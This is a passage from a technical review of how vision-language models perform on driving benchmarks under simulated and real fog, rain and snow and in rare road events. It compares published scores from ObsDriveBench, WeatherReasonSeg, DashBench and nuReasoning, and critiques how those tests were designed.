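Wu and Luo also changed the prompts. With the framework from the clean phase, their entry scored 58.96% on the corrupted data, nearly 12 points below its clean score, and revising the prompts raised this to 72.85%. The biggest improvement came from making the model consider both possible outcomes before answering a prediction question, which raised accuracy on those questions from 67.5% to 95.5%. According to the organisers' page, RoboSense Challenge's *Track #1* (2025), entrants could keep improving their systems with feedback from a public leaderboard,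 so some of the gain may come from fitting the test.

The official results from Kong and colleagues give the same team 66.14% in the clean phase and 56.75% in the corrupted phase. Most category scores in the corrupted phase closely match Wu and Luo's figures, but the official prediction score is 51.5%, while theirs is 95.5%. This accounts for nearly all of the 16-point difference between the two reports' overall corrupted-phase scores, and neither report explains it.

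The organisers' baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 42.5% to 43.7%. This comparison is cleaner in one way, because nobody tuned the baseline between phases, but the questions still differed. Entrants could also use information from outside the images. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) added nuScenes object annotations to the prompts in the corrupted phase. Fog does not affect a text list of objects, so a steady score from such a system is not evidence of robust vision.

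### Planned paths at three levels of severity

Another way to measure spatial ability is to ask a model where the car should go. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gave models corrupted nuScenes validation scenes and compared the planned path with the recorded one over the next 3 seconds. Unlike the October 2026 study, it separated mild, medium and severe versions of each corruption.

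They tested their own model, fine-tuned on nuScenes, with camera images alone and with top-down images made from lidar and radar data added. On clean data, its average error was 0.43 metres with cameras alone and 0.39 metres with all sensors.

| Corruption | Cameras: mild | Medium | Severe | All sensors: mild | Medium | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darkness | 0.51 m | 0.56 m | 0.89 m | 0.39 m | 0.40 m | 0.91 m |
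| Fog | 0.54 m | 0.56 m | 0.75 m | 0.39 m | 0.41 m | 0.44 m |
| Brightness | 0.50 m | 0.55 m | 0.61 m | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0.43 m |
| Motion blur | 0.50 m | 0.53 m | 0.55 m | 0.39 m | 0.40 m | 0.42 m |
| Snow | 0.47 m | 0.48 m | 0.51 m | 0.40 m | 0.41 m | 0.43 m |
| Rain | 0.49 m | 0.53 m | 0.52 m | 0.41 m | 0.40 m | 0.42 m |

With camera input alone, severe darkness doubled the error and severe fog raised it by about three quarters. These effects are much clearer than any on STRIDE-QA Bench, probably because the model was good at the task to begin with. Darkness did little harm below the severe level, so averaging over severity would hide the pattern.

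The extra sensors helped a lot in fog, even though Liao and colleagues corrupted the lidar data too. In severe darkness, the model with all sensors did as badly as the one with cameras alone, although the team had left the lidar data untouched because lidar works in the dark. Having good lidar data was evidently not enough to make the model rely on it. Adapting the model on 32 test samples beforehand cut the average error in darkness from 0.57 to 0.50 metres, but the corruption was then no longer new to the model.

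A second system, the team's version of OpenEMMA, had an error of 0.95 metres on clean data and between 1.07 and 1.11 metres under every corruption, with almost no difference between mild and severe. This flat result also needs careful interpretation, because OpenEMMA receives the car's speed and curvature over the previous 5 seconds and may be extending the old path while making little use of the camera images.

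Damage to the text can matter more than damage to the images. Deleting words from the prompt raised the camera-only model's path error to 1.92 metres, more than twice the error in severe darkness. Path error is only an indirect measure of spatial reasoning, because a car can follow the right path on an empty road even if the model cannot estimate how far away anything is.

### What simulated weather leaves out

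Simulation keeps the scene the same, so researchers can make a condition more severe step by step to find where performance breaks down. Liao and colleagues did this for darkness.

But most of these corruptions are simple edits to a 2D image. The fog formula in the October 2026 study doesn't account for distance, so a van 5 metres away loses as much contrast on average as one 50 metres away. In real fog, nearby objects stay fairly clear while distant ones fade. This hides distant traffic but also provides a clue to depth. Artificial fog could therefore make near objects too hard to see and far ones too easy.

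Artificial rain is similarly incomplete. Streaks drawn over a dry street do not make the road reflective. At night, a real wet road reflects headlights and traffic lights, and a model might mistake the reflections for objects or misjudge where a vehicle touches the ground. A lorry on a wet road also throws up spray that hides the lorry and whatever is behind it, while the rest of the view may be clear. Randomly placed blurred patches don't reproduce this.

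The October 2026 study drew the corruption settings separately for each image. If each of the four frames in a STRIDE-QA question had its own settings, the simulated glare would have jumped around between frames half a second apart, and an object hidden in one frame could have been visible in the next. Real glare from a low sun stays in roughly the same place and can hide the same car in all four frames.

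Finally, adding simulated bad weather to a picture leaves the traffic arranged as it was in good weather. In real snow, drivers leave longer gaps, and ploughed snow can narrow a lane or force pedestrians into the road. These changes alter the correct spatial answers as well as the look of the scene, so testing their effect requires recordings and measurements made in real bad weather.

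## How reliable is spatial reasoning in real fog, rain and snow?

On real recordings that include fog, rain, sleet and snow, the best model tested so far answers 88% of spatial questions correctly, and most others answer between a third and two thirds correctly. It is still unclear how many of the errors the weather causes, because no published study seems to have tested VLMs on the same spatial questions about the same real scenes in both clear and bad weather.

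### K-Radar, the source recordings

The main test, ObsDriveBench, takes its scenes from K-Radar, a South Korean dataset (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022). K-Radar contains 35,000 frames from a car with four stereo cameras, two lidars and a radar that measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. The drives cover fog, rain, sleet and snow, by day and by night.

Unlike nuScenes, K-Radar includes snow and fog scenes with measured object positions. Annotators drew its 93,300 three-dimensional boxes mostly from the lidar points. Where snow had eliminated the lidar returns, they used the radar, whose waves of about 4 millimetres pass through raindrops and snowflakes. A car's position can therefore be known even when the camera barely shows it. This matters in heavy snow, which covered the front camera lens and the lidar within five minutes of driving.

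The labels are narrower than those of nuScenes, though, covering only five classes (sedans, buses or trucks, pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles) and only objects in front of the car.

### What ObsDriveBench asks

Yan and colleagues (July 2026) took about 1,300 test frames from K-Radar and produced over 13,000 multiple-choice questions about them, plus another 14,000 for training. The model receives the camera picture along with the lidar and radar measurements, which the team drew as bird's-eye view (BEV) images. An ordinary VLM can process these like any other picture. The questions test three abilities:

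- **Observability awareness.** The model rates an object as fully, partly or not observable by a given sensor, picks the sensor with the most reliable view of it, and checks whether the sensors agree.
- **Spatial reliability.** The model matches objects between the camera picture and the BEV image, checks whether a spatial relation holds in both, and judges whether another road user might come into conflict with the ego vehicle.
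- **Risk-aware decisions.** The model identifies the most dangerous object or area, chooses a fallback action for poor visibility, and judges whether a proposed path is safe.

Unlike tests that accept only a position, the observability questions give credit for recognising that fog has hidden something.

Matching an object between the camera image and the BEV image is difficult because the left-to-right order of objects can differ between them. Suppose car A is 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left, and car B is 40 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, A appears 1,200 × 3/15 = 240 pixels left of the camera image's centre and B only 120 pixels left of it, but B is further left in the BEV image. A model that matches the cars by left-to-right order alone will swap them, so it also has to use depth. If both cars are 1.5 metres tall, A is 120 pixels tall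 in the camera image and B is 45, so A is probably nearer and matches the mark closer to the ego vehicle.

In heavy snow, B's 45 pixels may disappear from the camera picture and its points from the lidar image, while the radar image still has a bright patch 40 metres ahead. The model should then conclude that the patch is an object that isn't visible in the camera picture.

### The spatial scores

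Yan and colleagues tested 15 existing models, none of which had trained on the benchmark. These are the spatial results for seven of them:

| Model | Matching views | Relations | Interactions | Spatial average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| ReasonDrive | 85.6% | 78.8% | 65.6% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.2% | 60.9% | 78.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5 | 62.0% | 58.4% | 62.7% | 61.0% |
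| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.0% | 34.9% | 67.4% | 48.9% |
| InternVL3-38B | 29.6% | 50.8% | 62.2% | 47.4% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 7.6% | 28.3% | 62.8% | 32.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's model from February 2026, scored far higher than the other general models. ReasonDrive, a small model built for driving questions, came second. Alpamayo scored 7.6% on matching views, which is lower than random guessing would give, so many of its replies probably did not pick an option. The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published results on this benchmark.

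These scores are not comparable with those from camera-only tests such as NuScenes-SpatialQA, because the questions here are multiple-choice and none requires an estimate in metres. The BEV images also show the scene's layout from above, which gives the model much of the depth information it would otherwise have to estimate.

The published tables include no scores for models tested without any images. The closest experiment is by Yan and colleagues, who removed the lidar and radar images and gave three models only the camera picture. On questions about matching two views, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell only from 45.0% to 37.9%, ReCogDrive from 39.4% to 37.3%, and DriveLMM-o1 from 30.8% to 30.4%, although removing one view should reduce these questions to guesswork. The lowest scores in the standard test are around 25%, which would fit random choice among four options. If chance accuracy is 25%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B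 kept about two thirds of its lead over guessing. These models made little use of the lidar and radar images, perhaps because the answer options describe positions in words and the camera picture is often enough.

### Cautious answers and the location of the danger

| Model | Choosing a cautious action | Identifying the risk | Judging a path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
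| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.8% | 60.1% | 79.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 99.6% | 56.8% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.7% | 55.1% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 53.3% | 54.5% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models know they should be careful but do not fully understand what is risky. The claim about understanding risk is well supported, but the claim that models know to be careful may give them too much credit, because a cautious option such as slowing down is easy to recognise from its wording. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 93.6% and 94.7% on questions with such options, whichever of five combinations of sensor images it received. Alpamayo scored 99.6% on them even though it failed almost completely at matching views.

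The task's design also rewards caution. Testing whether a model responds to the scene would require adding cases where slowing down is the wrong answer, such as a clear motorway with fast traffic behind.

### Does the weather lower the scores?

Yan and colleagues report "consistent performance degradation" in adverse weather. Their spatial and decision scores are averages over all conditions, including normal weather, so there is no way to calculate a robustness gap from them. The only breakdown by weather is for one observability task, in which the model rates how well a given sensor can observe an object. This table shows part of it, with an average over ten of the eleven existing models that the breakdown includes:

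| Model | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2% | 52.1% | 49.8% | 55.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 39.1% | 53.6% | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 44.1% | 34.8% |
| Dolphins | 50.7% | 48.1% | 28.4% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Average of ten models | 37.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |

The average leaves out Perception-R1 because its row must be a mistake. Its five weather scores are all below 14% and match Alpamayo's to the second decimal. They are consistent with Alpamayo's overall score of 12.2% on this task, but they cannot average to Perception-R1's 46.4%. Someone evidently copied Alpamayo's scores into Perception-R1's row.

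In the printed results, only 4 of the 11 existing models do best in normal weather, or 3 of 10 without the faulty row, although the paper's text says most do. There is some sign that rain and fog lower scores, since 9 of the 10 models scored lower in rain than in normal weather and 8 scored lower in fog. In snow, 6 scored lower and 4 higher, and in sleet most scored higher. The average score drops slightly in snow and sleet, but only because of Dolphins, an older driving model. The other nine average slightly higher in both than in normal weather.

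It would be a mistake to conclude that snow is harmless, because the scenes differ in much more than weather. Paek and colleagues collected most of the bad-weather frames in Gangwon-do, the province with the heaviest snowfall in South Korea, and most of the urban frames in the city of Daejeon. Hamilton and Heckman (2026), in *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar*, list the contents of 19 K-Radar recordings, and their figures give a sense of how different the scenes are:

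- **Traffic.** The normal-weather recordings have 3.4 labelled objects per frame on average. The two rain recordings have 5.7, and the five with fog, sleet or snow have only 1.4.
- **Roads.** The fog and sleet recordings come from mountain roads. One of the rain recordings comes from an alleyway.
- **Light.** Seven of the 12 normal-weather recordings took place at night, while the fog, sleet and light-snow recordings took place by day.

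If these recordings are typical of ObsDriveBench, which may also use others, its "normal weather" scenes often show a dark road with several cars, while its "sleet" scenes show a mountain road in daylight with one car. These differences could easily hide a harmful effect of snow and sleet. They could also exaggerate the effect of rain, since the rain scenes are the most crowded.

The correct answers also change with the weather. An object that is fully observable on a clear day may be only partly observable in snow. A model that tends to answer "partly observable" regardless of the image will score higher in snow, even though it is no better at judging observability there.

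### Gemini's part in making the test

K-Radar's boxes supply the true positions, but VLMs largely wrote the questions. InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B drafted the observability labels and the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refined both. Gemini also had the highest spatial score, and Qwen3-VL-32B did best among the other general models. A model may find questions easier if they match its own phrasing and its own judgment of what is clearly visible.

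Annotators with PhD-level training in computer science and engineering then compared every question with the sensor images, the original boxes and the car's recorded path, and corrected errors. The final pass rates were 97.20% for spatial questions and 99.96%, or one failure in 2,500, for the other two groups. This check protects well against plainly wrong answers but less well against borderline ones. Whether a car in fog is "fully" or "partly" observable is a matter of degree, and two people labelling independently would surely disagree more than once in 2,500 cases. The annotators were checking existing answers, which makes it easy to accept a reasonable one.

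The scores are mixed evidence of bias toward the models that helped make the test. Helping did not guarantee a high score. InternVL3-38B helped write the questions but scored only 47.4% on the spatial ones. Gemini scored only 54.5% on rating observability, even though it had refined the labels, and 27.7% on choosing the sensor with the most reliable view. Gemini's 27-point lead over GPT-5 on spatial questions is probably mostly real, but it would be more convincing if a model from another company had refined the questions.

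### ObsDrive: training on normal weather, then on bad weather

Yan and colleagues also trained their own model, ObsDrive, to see whether the weaknesses can be fixed. Following the two stages described earlier, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on normal weather and then used reinforcement learning on bad weather. The normal-weather examples included written reasoning before each answer.

| Ability | Before training | After normal weather | After bad weather |
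| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observability awareness | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.3% |
| Spatial reliability | 48.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Risk-aware decisions | 67.5% | 84.9% | 86.4% |

ObsDrive gained 35 points in spatial reliability, 31 of them from the normal-weather training stage. The original model mostly lacked familiarity with this kind of question, and bad-weather training added comparatively little.

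On the observability task with results broken down by weather, by contrast, training on normal weather raised the score in normal weather from 41.6% to 65.4% but lowered it in snow from 44.1% to 37.1% and in sleet from 42.2% to 38.4%. The resulting 28-point gap between normal weather and snow is the clearest effect of distribution shift in the paper. One likely reason is that the model learned how often each answer is correct in normal weather and kept giving the same mix of answers in snow. The second stage closed most of the gap, with scores of 63.5% in snow and 68.0% in normal weather, but by then the model had already seen snow in training.

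ObsDrive's score for judging paths rose from 52.2% to 98.1% after the first stage and 99.0% after the second, while no existing model scored above 79.2%. The gain looks suspiciously large. The test mixes feasible paths with deliberately altered ones, so ObsDrive may have learned to recognise the alterations, which is easier than working out whether a path is safe.

Results on other datasets also suggest that much of the improvement is specific to this benchmark. On DriveBench, with its simulated corruptions, ObsDrive beat the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B in all 20 comparisons, but by only 1 point on average and never by more than 2.4. The team also used real night and rain scenes from the test set of DriveLMM-o1, which draws on nuScenes:

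| Accuracy on real scenes | Night, camera | Night, camera and lidar | Rain, camera | Rain, camera and lidar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.2% | 73.0% | 55.9% | 62.9% |
| ObsDrive | 64.5% | 74.0% | 54.3% | 64.1% |

With both camera and lidar, ObsDrive scored about 1 point higher than the original model. With the camera alone in rain, it scored 1.6 points lower, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Giving the original model a lidar image helped much more than the training did, adding 9 points at night and 7 in rain.

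### Camera and radar on the same foggy road

Hamilton and Heckman used K-Radar to test position more directly. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to list the objects ahead with their type, distance and direction, using either the camera or the radar. The training recordings included no fog or light snow. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of listed objects that are correct with the share of real objects that are listed.

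In the unfamiliar weather, the camera version's F1 fell to 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow. More than 90% of the object types it listed were not in the scene. Both radar versions in the comparison kept an F1 above 0.44 in every condition. Both sensors recorded the same road at the same moment, so differences in traffic cannot explain the gap.

But Hamilton and Heckman caution that this is not a controlled comparison of sensors. The radar versions first learned to imitate the features of a strong, pretrained vision encoder, and the camera version skipped that stage. The camera version was also a small network trained on 12 recordings, so its collapse in fog does not mean that Gemini or GPT-5 would collapse in the same conditions. Each type of bad weather had only one recording, and the fog recording averages fewer than one labelled object per frame, so a model that lists a typical amount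 of traffic will be wrong most of the time.

Radar did not make the distances accurate either. Across all test recordings, the average distance error for correctly named objects was 17.0 metres with the camera and 10.9 to 16.6 metres with the radar versions, although the radar itself measures distance to within a metre. Hamilton and Heckman suggest that generating distances as text may be the wrong method, and that a component that outputs a number directly would do better.

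An early version of their model also guessed from what it had learned about typical traffic and ignored the radar data. Its training error fell normally, but it produced identical descriptions when they replaced the radar data with zeros or random noise. The cause was a mismatch in scale between the radar vectors and the language model's word vectors, and rescaling the radar vectors fixed it.

### WeatherReasonSeg: simulated and real weather

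*WeatherReasonSeg* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find an object from an indirect description and mark its pixels. The score for each image is the overlap between the area the model marks and the object's true area, divided by the total area the two cover. If each covers 1,000 pixels and 600 coincide, the score is 600/1,400, or 43%.

The benchmark has a simulated part and a real part. For the simulated part, Du and colleagues added fog, rain and snow at three levels of severity to images from ReasonSeg, an existing set of general photographs, and kept the original queries. The real part has 35,910 queries about street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives average scores, with the simulated weather at its most severe:

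| Model | Clear | Simulated fog | Simulated rain | Simulated snow | Real fog | Real rain | Real snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seg-Zero-7B | 57.5 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 40.6 | 35.1 | 36.8 |
| Seg-R1 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 35.4 | 30.9 | 26.7 | 29.4 |
| LISA-7B | 48.7 | 39.4 | 38.7 | 36.6 | 18.9 | 11.5 | 14.9 |
| Grounded-SAM | 21.3 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 23.7 | 18.8 | 15.3 |

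The simulated part gives solid evidence that degraded images make objects harder to find. With the same pictures and queries, all four models lost between 8 and 20 points in severe weather. Snow lowered scores the most and fog the least. Scores did not always fall as the weather got worse, since Seg-R1 scored higher in moderate simulated snow (44.2) than in light snow (37.7).

Unlike simpler simulated fog, this fog takes distance into account. The share of an object's light that gets through is *t* = exp(−*βd*), where *d* is the object's distance and *β* is the fog's density. The severity levels don't correspond to real visibility. Severe fog uses *β* = 2.0, so if *d* were in metres, an object 5 metres away would keep less than 0.01% of its contrast, and no model could score 49.9 on such images. The depth must therefore be on a relative scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, the farthest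 point keeps about 14% of its contrast.

The real and simulated parts use different images and queries, and the real part has no clear-weather score for comparison, so its lower scores are not evidence that real weather impairs the models more than simulated weather. Grounded-SAM scored higher in real fog than on the clear photographs of the simulated part. Du and colleagues write that fog and night caused the largest drops in real conditions, but all four models scored higher in real fog than in real rain, snow or darkness.

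Du and colleagues also compare the models with SAM2, a segmentation model that received the true location of each object as a box. SAM2 scored 80 to 82 in real fog, rain and snow, so the outlines were still recoverable from the images, and the other models' errors come mainly from failing to find the right object. They attribute these failures to the weather's effect on reasoning, but the queries may be hard in any weather.

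The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can recognise an object from its role, so it provides limited evidence about spatial relations. One of its five query types is called "Relationship", but the rules for writing the real-weather queries forbid any mention of position or direction, including phrases such as "close to the curb". Seg-Zero scored only 1 to 2 points lower on relationship queries than on queries about what an object is for.

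### Winter dashcam clips

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) introduces AWDB, a dataset of 509 dashcam-style clips with human annotations. The clips fall into four groups, with or without snow and with or without a hazardous event. Models identified winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy but detected accidents with only 51% to 79% accuracy. Giving them five frames per second instead of one generally improved their answers, especially for open models.

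A model can thus recognise a snowy road almost perfectly and still miss what is happening on it. But AWDB provides little evidence on spatial reasoning. Its annotations describe the scene, the weather and any hazard, and its main measures of answer quality compare the model's description with a human one. A description that puts a car on the left instead of the right can still score well, because only one word is wrong.

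A larger set, *AD2-Bench* (2025), has 70,000 questions about 10,000 real road images of bad weather and complex scenes. Experts annotated all of them by hand, so no model is scored on questions it helped to write.

### Which tests isolate the weather?

To measure the effect of weather alone, a test has to keep the scene and the question the same and change only the conditions. Three of the studies covered so far do this with fog, rain or snow and publish the accuracy or the changes in answers, and all of them use simulated weather:

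- *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* is the only one with questions about distance and direction in traffic. It found small and mixed changes in fog, but the models were already weak in clear conditions.
- The simulated part of WeatherReasonSeg found clear losses, on general photographs and with few spatial queries.
- Gangisetty and colleagues found many changed answers, mostly to questions about what a driver should do.

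DriveBench also reuses its scenes and questions, but most of those concern motion and actions.

None of the real-weather results meets this standard. Gangisetty and colleagues also tested real photographs, on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 78.3% in clear scenes, 74.3% in snow, 72.6% in fog and 69.0% in rain. The photographs for each condition show different streets and have different correct answers, so the gaps in scores cannot be attributed to weather alone. The K-Radar results have the same problem.

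*ACDC* (2021), the source of the real images in WeatherReasonSeg, describes recordings of the same scenes in normal and adverse conditions. Du and colleagues used only the adverse ones, so a natural next step would be to run the same models on the normal-condition recordings. The two sets don't match perfectly, because the camera sat in front of the windshield in normal conditions and behind it in fog, rain and snow.

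A Canadian winter dataset with lidar and three-dimensional boxes is the better candidate for testing distances in metres. According to *CADC and CADC+*, an online guide, the dataset's extension adds clear-weather drives on the same roads. Traffic would still differ between drives, so researchers could reuse identical questions only for fixed objects, such as signs and buildings. For moving cars, they would need new answers from the new drives' boxes, and would have to match the questions for distance and the number of objects nearby.

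## Can models locate hazards in rare road events?

Models cannot yet locate hazards precisely unless they have trained on the same kind of question. In the most detailed test, Google's Gemini models placed fewer than 3% of objects correctly, while a much smaller model reached 46% after training. But that test is very strict, and no study has shown that models locate objects less accurately in rare events than in ordinary traffic.

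A rare road event is a situation that ordinary driving data hardly contains, such as a collision, debris or an unusual road user. Researchers also call these events corner cases or long-tail scenarios. Suppose a ladder falls off a van and lands 25 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 1 metre to the right. A model might name the event (a ladder has fallen), locate it (25 metres ahead, slightly to the right) or choose an action (brake). A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, for example by advising braking without locating the ladder.

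### How researchers collect rare events

One way to find rare events is to search the logs of test vehicles. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut logs from Motional, a driverless-car company, into more than 100,000 clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 based on the front-camera view, and experts checked the clips rated 5 or higher and accepted 81.72% of them. An unusual object counted only if it made the car brake, yield, change lanes or otherwise alter its behaviour.

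This rule excludes irrelevant oddities, but it also excludes hazards that the car failed to react to. The search also misses hazards that Gemini overlooked or that only the side cameras recorded. Most of the resulting 20,000 clips show moderately unusual driving. Work zones make up 42.8% of the training clips, and only 0.4% of all clips are rated 9 or 10, the ratings for an imminent collision or a highly atypical hazard.

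Dashcam archives have nearly the opposite bias, because people mostly save footage of crashes. MM-AU, a large dashcam archive, has 9,142 clips of collisions and 626 of other events. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DashBench, a benchmark that combines a balanced sample from MM-AU with non-collision events from social media. It includes only clips in which 16 evenly spaced frames clearly show the event, which favours slow and obvious events over brief ones.

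Dashcam clips usually lack lidar. They can also make the task easier than it was for the driver if the model sees the clip through to the crash. According to *Vision and Language* (2026), many hazards in COOOL, another dashcam benchmark, cover less than 50 by 50 pixels when the driver begins to react. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, an adult who appears 50 pixels tall is 42 metres away, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 3 seconds.

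Researchers can also stage events in a simulator, as *SteerVLA* (2026) does with 11 rare scenarios from the Bench2Drive benchmark, but computer graphics differ from camera pictures. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead edits hazards into real nuScenes pictures. From 850 scenes and 21 types of hazard, a VLM picked 3,446 suitable combinations. An image editor added the hazards, then a VLM reviewed the results and kept 3,181. People checked 168 of these and accepted 163.

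The edits leave the rest of the scene unchanged, so other traffic doesn't react to the hazard. Cars in front of a collapsed road surface don't brake, for example, although in real life their brake lights might be the first warning. The VLM review also favours hazards that a VLM can easily detect.

### Naming the event

CODA-LM was the first benchmark to score VLMs automatically on driving corner cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (WACV 2025). They built it from 9,768 real pictures of unusual objects or unusual examples of common ones, and reserved 500 for testing. Models describe everything that matters in the scene, describe one marked object, and give driving advice. GPT-4 scores each answer by comparing it with a reference text, with scores given here on a scale up to 100.

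OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 57.5 on whole scenes, 56.3 on marked objects and 63.3 on advice. CODA-VLM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining pictures, scored 55.0, 77.7 and 58.1. Each marked object has a red box around it, so the model has to describe the hazard but not find it. GPT-4V also drafted the reference texts, which people then corrected, so its lead on whole scenes and advice may partly come from phrasing it shares with those texts.

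DashBench extends this approach from objects in still images to events in video. It has 1,709 clips in 88 categories, averaging 7.7 seconds each. Manalu and colleagues (November 2026) tested 25 video models with five prompts. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, accepted an explanation if it matched the reference on the cause, the road users involved and the timing. Its verdicts agreed closely with human judges' on a sample of answers.

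| Model | Reports an event | Explains it correctly when asked | Includes it in a plain description | Average of five prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 46.5% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9% | 39.6% | 29.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.0% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.0% | 22.0% | 14.5% | 18.5% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 76.4% | 19.1% | 11.5% | 16.1% |

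The first column has little value by itself. DashBench contains no clips of normal driving, so a model that reported danger every time would score 100%. The prompt also encourages this answer by asking what unusual or dangerous event is happening. The explanations are much harder to guess, and even GPT-5 got more than half of them wrong. The seven models specialised for driving did worse, averaging at most 10.0%.

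Some of these failures could occur because the model sees too few frames of the event. To test this, Manalu and colleagues took 823 clips in which the event lasted less than half the clip and drew all 16 frames from the event. GPT-5's average rose only from 34.4% to 38.2%. Other failures may be disagreements about what is unusual. In 134 clips, the labelled event is a car or truck overtaking the ego vehicle, which many drivers would call normal traffic.

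*VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the normal clips that DashBench lacks. It divides 40-second dashcam videos into clips of 4 to 6 seconds, each labelled as a collision, a near-collision or normal driving. The normal clips come from the same videos as the incidents, so the camera and weather are usually the same and the road is similar. The test set has 66 clips of each kind. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B classified nearly every clip as normal and scored 35.4%, close to chance. After fine-tuning it scored 77.3%, though the gain may be overstated if clips from one video ended up in both training and test data.

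GPT-5 almost always reported an event and Cosmos-Reason1 almost never did, so detection rates are hard to interpret without false-alarm rates. Neither test scores whether a model locates the hazard correctly. In DashBench, an explanation could put a swerving truck on the wrong side of the road and still pass.

### Locating objects near the event

nuReasoning (May 2026) tests location directly. The cars carried lidar, from which software computed the positions of surrounding objects in metres. Gemini 3 Flash picked out the objects in the pictures that were relevant to driving, and a program matched them to the lidar positions and dropped uncertain matches. The 16,437 test questions come from three kinds of annotation:

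- **Spatial:** where an object is, how far away it is, how it will move, and whether its path will cross the ego vehicle's.
- **Decision:** what the ego vehicle should do, and what the traffic lights and signs require.
- **Counterfactual:** whether a different action would have been safe, suboptimal or unsafe.

The spatial questions can be about any relevant object, not just the one that makes the event unusual. In a work zone, for example, a question may be about the position of an ordinary parked car.

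#### How the coordinate answers are scored

A coordinate answer counts as a hit if its straight-line distance from the true position is within a fixed limit:

- **Position in the picture.** The scale runs from 0 to 1,000 along each side, and the answer must be within 8 units of the centre of the object's box. On a picture of 1600 by 900 pixels, this is 13 pixels sideways or 7 pixels up or down.
- **Position on the ground.** The answer must be within 1 metre of the object's true position relative to the ego vehicle.
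- **Future path.** The model gives ten positions of another road user over the next 5 seconds, and the average error must be at most 1 metre.

These limits are much stricter than those in earlier sections. A model that put the ladder 23.5 metres ahead instead of 25 would be marked wrong, although tolerance-based accuracy would accept any distance from about 19 to 31 metres. The picture limit also ignores the size of the object, so a model that pointed at the cab of a large truck would miss because the centre of the box is further back. Distance questions are more lenient, with a margin of 1 metre plus 5% of the true distance.

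| Question type (number of questions) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on nuReasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position in the picture (617) | 3.7% | 0.2% | 57.5% |
| Position on the ground (466) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Distance (451) | 14.4% | 10.0% | 74.9% |
| Path of another road user (422) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Driving decision (1,017) | 44.4% | 41.0% | 58.4% |
| Risk of another action (3,051) | 37.7% | 44.7% | 86.5% |

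Gemini 3.1 Pro got 2.4% of the two kinds of position question right (26 of 1,083), and Gemini 3 Flash got 2.9%. Strict limits are only part of the reason. Huang and colleagues' combined error figure implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro's positions in the image were off by about 250 units on average, a quarter of the frame. The error would be much smaller if the model had found the right object but located it imprecisely. It may have picked the wrong object or written the coordinates in a different order from the one the scoring expects.

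Despite its low hit rate, Gemini can identify some of the layout. It answered 69.2% of the multiple-choice geometry questions correctly, compared with 41.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B without training. These questions ask, for instance, for an object's relative position or which camera shows it. A rough location may be enough to decide which way to steer, but not to judge whether the car will fit past the ladder.

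No model without task training predicted future paths to within 1 metre. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error was 38 metres, about the same as if it had assumed that a car travelling at 50 km/h was standing still. Qwen3.5-9B's was 426 metres, farther than any car could travel in 5 seconds in city traffic, so it was probably answering in the wrong units or coordinates.

#### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning on nuReasoning raised the hit rate for positions to 46.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 52.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of the gain must come from real spatial skill, since hitting positions within a metre requires a good estimate of each object's distance and direction. But the models also learned the benchmark's conventions. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at counting nearby lanes rose from 0% to 98.2%, probably because it learned which lanes count as nearby.

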